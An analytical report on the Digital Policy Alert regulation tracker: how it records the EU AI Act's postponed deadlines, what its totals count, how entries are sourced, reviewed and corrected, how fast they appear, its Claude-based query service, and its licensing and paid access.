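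Many laws set their own starting dates, and the tracker's analysts enter these in advance. This helps companies plan ahead, but the future events already have the status "in force", and some have titles in the past tense. In May 2026, the Digital Policy Alert had an entry called "Implemented AI Act including testing requirement" for 2 August 2026, when the testing rules for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III were due to start.

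The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the duties for those systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for high-risk AI built into products, such as lifts and toys, to 2 August 2028. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the law's entry into force as 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The old dates were still the law until then, so the tracker was right to keep them through the spring, even though the Council and Parliament had agreed on the new ones in May.

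After the amendment, the team revised the timelines of the AI Act's parts, with uneven results.

| Part of the AI Act | "In force" dates before the amendment | "In force" dates after it |
|---|---|---|
| Design requirement | 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 | Include 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| Testing requirement | 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2026 only |

The Digital Policy Alert's *Design requirements for high-risk AI systems* lists both new dates, which match the Council of the EU's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also shows the Annex III rules moving from August 2026 to December 2027.

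The timeline for the testing requirement is more confusing. In August 2026, the Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions* still had an event on 2 August 2026, but it now covered provisions that did start on time, including the Act's framework for trying out AI systems in real-world conditions. The 2027 event was gone, and no other event in 2027 or 2028 replaced it. A company using this timeline alone would not learn when the postponed testing duties begin.

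Registration has the longest schedule. The Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration documentation requirement* has "in force" events in August 2026, December 2027, August 2028 and August 2030. The 2028 date is a cutoff for older systems, which do not have to comply immediately, and the 2030 date is a deadline for those that public authorities use. Because one policy change can have four "in force" dates, users need the descriptions to tell which duty each date refers to.

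The team replaced the old dates in these timelines without adding an event for the postponement. It recorded the Omnibus separately, and the Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359) including testing requirements* gives 27 July as the date of entry into force. Someone who reads only the AI Act's testing or registration timeline can't tell that the schedule changed. This makes delays hard to study, because the record of the affected rule no longer shows that a government missed or moved a deadline. A researcher interested in postponements would have to keep dated copies of the timelines.

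### What the totals count

In April 2026, *Digital Policy Alert (DPA) Activity Tracker*, in the Civic Tech Field Guide's directory of civic technology projects, listed 23,243 events advancing 12,806 policy changes, or about 1.8 events per change. The AI Act's long timeline is unusual, and many policy changes must have only one event.

Interventions can be confused with events. Fritz and Giardini use "intervention" to mean a policy change, and Giardini said in July 2025 that the database had recently passed 10,000 interventions. That is consistent with a total of 12,806 nine months later. A figure of 23,000 "interventions" is actually a count of events.

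Neither total counts laws. The team divides the AI Act by instrument into at least nine policy changes, and it divides the law that amends the Act, the Digital Omnibus, in the same way. The Council voted on the Digital Omnibus once, on 29 June 2026. The Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation (2025/0359)* records this vote for the testing requirement, and separate entries record it for design, cybersecurity and business registration.

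The four timelines also differ in how many events they list up to and including the Council's vote. The testing requirement has five, and the cybersecurity and registration requirements have four each. The design requirement has seven, because its timeline includes the positions that the Council and Parliament took in March 2026 and a committee step between them. Together, the timelines list 20 events for a single law that went through eight distinct steps. If the analysts had entered every step in every timeline, there would be 32 events for the same EU actions.

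Policy changes are therefore the better unit for counting the rules governments are working on, and events are better for measuring how much activity the team has recorded. To count laws, a researcher would have to group the entries by the act they belong to.

Growth in the total is also a poor measure of growth in regulation. The University of Zurich's *The Digital Policy Alert* put the number of policy changes at over 3,800 in about 2023, less than a third of the April 2026 figure. Over that period, governments adopted many new rules, but the team also added countries in Africa and Southeast Asia.

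Evenett and Fritz counted 71 regulatory developments in the first quarter of 2020 and 217 in the first quarter of 2022, and concluded that state intervention was accelerating. Comparing the same quarter of each year rules out seasonal effects. But the tracker did not launch until April 2021, so its analysts compiled the 2020 figures mostly or entirely in retrospect, while they could record early 2022 developments as they happened. The increase may therefore partly reflect a change in how analysts recorded developments.

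An analyst looking back can easily find a law that passed, but is more likely to miss a proposal that was dropped after a few weeks or a consultation whose web page has since disappeared. In the 2022 report, 41% of the 1,731 steps were still pending. If proposals made up the same share of activity in early 2020, a good part of that activity was of the kind most easily missed.

Still, retrospective recording is unlikely to explain the whole increase. If the true level had been 217 in both quarters, the team would have missed two-thirds of the developments in early 2020. That seems like too many to miss, since most G20 and European governments keep their official records online. The team also adds the earlier steps of laws that were still in progress, which raises the 2020 count. Activity most likely did rise, but by less than threefold. Repeating the 2020 count in the current database, with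 the same countries and the same unit, would show how many developments the first count missed.

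## How entries are sourced, checked, updated and shared

The Digital Policy Alert team says on its website that its staff collect, classify and "personally review" every new regulation. Fritz and Giardini describe the workflow in the summary of their handbook as a combination of "human intelligence and technology", but they don't specify there which tasks the software performs. Readers have to piece together the steps from detection to publication using the team's other tools and the entries themselves.

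### From detection to publication

Software probably does much of the searching. Clairk (earlier spelled CLaiRK), the team's suite of tools for reading legal texts, offers personalised trackers for "all relevant official sources" in the G20, Europe and Southeast Asia, according to its Digital Policy Alert page in August 2026. The team must therefore have programs that regularly check the websites of parliaments, ministries and regulators for new documents. It probably uses them for the database too, but hasn't confirmed this.

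An analyst then has to decide whether a document falls within the tracker's scope, divide it into policy changes, fill in the fields and write a summary. The summaries follow a template. On 7 June 2026, a Digital Policy Alert search page showed ten entries, mostly on acts of international bodies. All ten summaries began with the date, and most then named who had acted. The template makes an entry easier to compare with its source. A language model could draft such summaries for staff to correct, which would be consistent with the promise of personal review, but the team hasn't said whether it works this way.

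Each entry then goes through a two-step review before publication. Evenett and Fritz mentioned this review in 2022, as did Giardini in July 2025, and the Digital Policy Alert still promised it for all entries on its website in May 2026. None of these sources defined the two steps. The phrase most naturally means that one colleague checks the analyst's draft and another approves it. But it could also mean that analysts check their own work before an editor reads it, which would be a weaker safeguard.

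The entries give some idea of what the review misses. Two of the ten on the June search page contain a mismatch that a reviewer could have spotted without opening the source:

- The entry on a promise by twenty World Trade Organization members not to tax electronic transmissions has the date 8 May. Its summary gives 7 May as the day they made the promise and 8 May as the day it took effect. The label is "declaration adoption", so the date should be 7 May.
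- The entry on a joint statement about AI-generated images describes 61 data protection authorities, including those of Australia, Hong Kong and New Zealand. The only implementer listed is the European Union, so a search by implementer for Australia would probably miss it.

Neither mistake is serious. International texts are also harder to code than national laws, so the error rate for ordinary statutes may well be lower. The entry on New York's RAISE Act lists the wrong penalties, which is more worrying. A reviewer could only have caught that error by reading the signed law, which suggests that reviewers don't always compare entries with the legal text.

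### What an official source can prove

The team has good reason to rely on official documents that governments publish, because it can then work without their cooperation. Evenett and Fritz noted that some governments had pressured the international bodies that monitor trade policy, or had failed to give them accurate information on time.

In 2022, Evenett and Fritz wrote that the Digital Policy Alert and the Global Trade Alert relied "almost entirely" on official records. The Digital Policy Alert team now makes a stronger claim on its website, promising official sources for every entry. The database labels individual links "Official", which suggests that analysts can also attach other kinds of sources, so users should check for the label.

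The kind of official source can matter a lot, as Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence shows. The Digital Policy Alert entry for the law's design requirements taking effect on 1 March 2026 has one link, marked "Official", to a Ministry of Science and Technology item titled "National Assembly passes Artificial Intelligence Law". The link is good evidence that the National Assembly passed the law, which it did on 10 December 2025.

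The ministry's news item is weaker evidence for the rest of the entry. A reader needs the text of the law to check the exact duty to mark AI-generated content, its exceptions and who counts as a provider. An announcement of the vote could give the planned starting date, but it couldn't confirm that the law took effect then. The ministry also had a stake, because it had run the public consultation on the draft. Evenett and Fritz warned that the facts about government intervention often conflict with official narratives, and a ministry's news item is closer to such a narrative than a statute is.

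The timeline of the same policy change extends to 1 September 2027, a compliance deadline that comes from a separate decision listing high-risk AI systems. Anyone relying on that deadline should check its event for a link to the decision, since the item about the December vote is unlikely to cover it.

Translation adds another risk, because the legally binding text is in Vietnamese and the tracker's summary is in English. Words such as "provider" and "high-risk" have precise meanings in the EU's AI Act, and an English-speaking reader may assume that the Vietnamese terms mean the same. Classifying both laws under "Design requirement", as the tracker does, encourages this assumption. A lawyer who reads Vietnamese can settle the question by following the official link, but most users will depend on the analyst's wording or on machine translation.

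The foundation is franker about these limits in the contract for its older database. Global Trade Alert's *Data — Terms of Use* (2026) warns subscribers that official sources are often ambiguous, that some are redacted or available only in local languages, and that governments implement some measures through informal channels. If an official document contains an error, the database may repeat it. The contract doesn't cover the Digital Policy Alert, but the same problems arise wherever analysts work from government websites. For example, a regulator may persuade a platform in a private meeting to remove a feature. If the regulator publishes nothing, analysts have no official document to link to, and the tracker will have no entry.

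Late publication causes a milder problem. Nobody outside Italy's data protection authority could have recorded its fine against OpenAI on the day of the decision, but an analyst could have corrected the date in the tracker once the document was public.

### Corrections

The Digital Policy Alert doesn't seem to have a published corrections policy. Its team invites feedback by email. The team evidently revises entries, as it did with the AI Act's postponed dates, but doesn't mark the changes in the timelines.

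The Global Trade Alert makes a narrow formal commitment to correct errors. If a subscriber reports a material factual error in writing, the foundation must make commercially reasonable efforts to investigate. If it confirms the error, it must correct the entry or publish a clarification as soon as reasonably practicable. This duty covers only mistakes the foundation made in processing the information, not those it copied from a government.

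Under such a rule, the wrong penalties in the RAISE Act entry would probably qualify if the team took them from an outdated draft, but a misprint in an official gazette would not. The Digital Policy Alert makes no comparable public promise, so anyone who cites an entry in research should save a dated copy of it, along with the official document.

### How quickly entries appear

The website advertises "Daily Updates" and says that the team updates entries continuously. Read literally, this means that the database changes every day, but it doesn't commit the team to recording an event within a day or any other set period. Readers have to work out the actual delay from the entries.

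On 7 June 2026, the newest event on the search page was the Council of Europe's release of draft guidelines on language models on 12 May. The team had therefore recorded that event within 26 days, and the trade promise of 7 May within 31 days. Analysts are unlikely to have entered either event in advance. The search covered only 74 policy changes, mostly by international bodies, which may have done nothing relevant after 12 May, so the lack of later events is not evidence of a backlog.

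A later example suggests a shorter delay but is less reliable evidence. On 21 November 2026, a Digital Policy Alert page listed the European Commission's submission of the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. That entry may have been made before the submission, because the Commission schedules its proposals and the tracker's analysts often enter scheduled events in advance. The same page already listed an event for 30 November, when Ghana's central bank was due to close a consultation on credit risk.

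A March 2025 chart of quarterly changes on the Digital Policy Alert's e-commerce platforms page gives a rough estimate of the typical delay. It showed 352 changes for 2024, an average of 88 a quarter, and 70 for the first quarter of 2025, which wasn't over yet. If governments were as active as in 2024, the team had already recorded about 80% of a full quarter's changes. Even if the chart dates from the last day of March, that implies a typical delay of about 18 days. Using the first quarter of 2024 as the benchmark, when there were 102 changes, gives about 28 days.

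Both results depend on the assumption about activity, and if regulation was increasing, the real delay was longer. The chart also doesn't separate out events entered in advance, which would make the team look faster than it was. Still, a backlog of several months would have left the unfinished quarter almost empty, so the team was probably recording most new developments in this field within a few weeks.

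Changes to existing entries can take much longer, as the outdated starting date for the RAISE Act shows. A company can reasonably use the tracker for early warning of new bills, but it should check the official text before relying on a deadline.

The totals on the website don't show how fast the team adds entries. In May 2026 the overview listed more than 16,000 policy changes since 2021, while the Civic Tech Field Guide had listed 12,806 at the end of April. At the average rate since the launch, about 210 a month, the team would have needed 15 months to add the difference, so the two totals presumably count different things.

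### What is free

The database is free to browse. In 2022, Evenett and Fritz described a free notification service for new developments, and the handbook's summary still lists it among the tracker's tools. Threads are collections of entries on one international issue, and users can email the team to suggest a missing thread. Besides the national digests, the team publishes longer reports that compare countries on subjects such as data governance and AI.

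| Service | Use | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Search page and charts | Finding policy changes and following their timelines | Free |
| Notifications | Learning of new developments | Free in 2022 |
| Threads, digests and reports | Background on an issue or country | Published on the website |
| Clairk | Reading and comparing legal texts | Free in May 2026 |
| Connection to Claude | Asking questions in plain language | Free during the 2026 beta |
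| Professional and enterprise plans | Not publicly specified | Paid, announced for April 2026 |

Clairk can fill some of the gaps in a tracker entry. It has the full text of laws and highlights the differences between versions, so users can see what an amendment changed. It also has a chatbot, which the team says it trained on official sources, that answers in the user's language. Organisations with confidential work can host the texts and the language model themselves. But Clairk's advertised coverage is narrower than the database's because it leaves out the eight African countries that the team added to the tracker.

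### The connection to Claude

In early 2026, the Digital Policy Alert (2026) team told subscribers by email that they could query the database through Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The connection uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI models to access outside data. When a user types a question, Claude retrieves the relevant entries and writes an answer that cites the official sources, governments, economic activities and dates. The Global Trade Alert (2026) announced the same service for its own records on 17 March.

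The email promises "verified, source-cited answers", but the team can only have verified the entries, because it can't review answers that Claude writes on demand. Claude could repeat a mistake in an entry or misread a correct one. For instance, it might treat the annulled Italian fine against OpenAI as valid because the latest status in that timeline is "in force".

Questions that ask for a number need particular care. In one example, the Global Trade Alert asked how many sanctions governments had adopted over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Claude found 610 separate measures. A similar question about AI laws in the Digital Policy Alert could return a count of events, policy changes or laws, and the email mixes up the first two. Users should therefore ask Claude which unit it counted and which filters it applied.

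### The missing download buttons

In July 2025, Giardini described the tracker as "interactive, portable and free". At the time, users could export data from its charts. The e-commerce page of March 2025 had Excel and CSV (plain-text table) buttons, and a Digital Policy Alert page with regional and country charts still had them on 6 January 2026. By 1 April, a similar page offered only a graph and a table. The page of 21 November had no export buttons either.

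The team hasn't publicly explained why the export buttons are gone. It may have reserved exports for the paid plans, which were due that same April. Or the buttons may have disappeared in a redesign, since the wording of the filters and the selection of charts changed over the same months. The email to subscribers presents Claude as a way to avoid downloads, which suggests that some kind of download still existed then. It could now be behind a login or elsewhere on the site.

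The buttons sat beside individual charts, so they probably exported the numbers in each chart, not the full entries. Now that they are gone, anyone who wants to reproduce a chart must copy the table by hand. Researchers who need thousands of complete entries may have needed the team's help even when the buttons existed.

### An open licence and paid access

The Civic Tech Field Guide lists all of the tracker's content under the Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 International licence. The tracker's website doesn't appear to confirm this on its main pages. The directory is probably right, because its listing repeats the introduction from the tracker's search page word for word and may have taken the licence from there too. But a directory can't grant rights on the foundation's behalf, so anyone planning to republish a large part of the database should ask the team for written confirmation.

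If the licence applies, people may copy, translate, adapt and redistribute the content for any purpose, including commercial ones. They must credit the source, link to the licence and indicate any changes, without implying that the foundation endorses them. A consultancy could, for example, translate the entries on AI laws into Spanish and sell them in a report, as long as it met these conditions. The licence would not cover the laws and ministry pages that the entries link to, since the foundation doesn't own those.

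A publisher can charge for access to openly licensed content because the licence governs what people may do with the content once they have it. It doesn't oblige the foundation to deliver the content in a convenient format, keep a server running or answer questions. The foundation can charge for a fast data connection, support or custom alerts while leaving the entries free to read and reuse. The licence also lets the owner offer the same material on other terms or stop distributing it, but people who already hold a copy under the open licence keep their rights.

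The terms of the paid plans will determine how much of this freedom matters in practice. No price list for the Digital Policy Alert seems to be public, and it isn't clear whether the plans started in April as announced. The foundation's other database offers a possible model. Global Trade Alert's *Commercial and Distribution Licensing Framework* (2026), dated 13 April, has three tiers:

| Tier | What the customer may do |
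|---|---|
| Standard internal use | Analyse the data internally and draw on it for occasional client work |
| Derived commercial licence | Use the data to produce its own scores, ratings or analysis for sale |
| Redistribution licence | Show recognisable entries to outsiders, for example in a dashboard or chatbot |

The price of redistributing data depends partly on the number of outside users, with standard bands from 100 to 10,000. Non-profit organisations can ask for adjusted terms but have no right to a discount. Subscribers may not share unprocessed data outside their organisation or build a database that largely replicates the original.

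These restrictions are much tighter than the Creative Commons licence, which lets a company put the tracker's entries into its own chatbot without paying for permission. The foundation could adopt similar restrictions for the Digital Policy Alert's paid data connection, but subscribers would then have to follow the contract for data received that way, even if the same entries were open to everyone on the website. Users of both databases also need to keep the records apart, because permission to republish entries from one doesn't extend to the other, even when both cover the same law, as they do with Vietnam's technology law.
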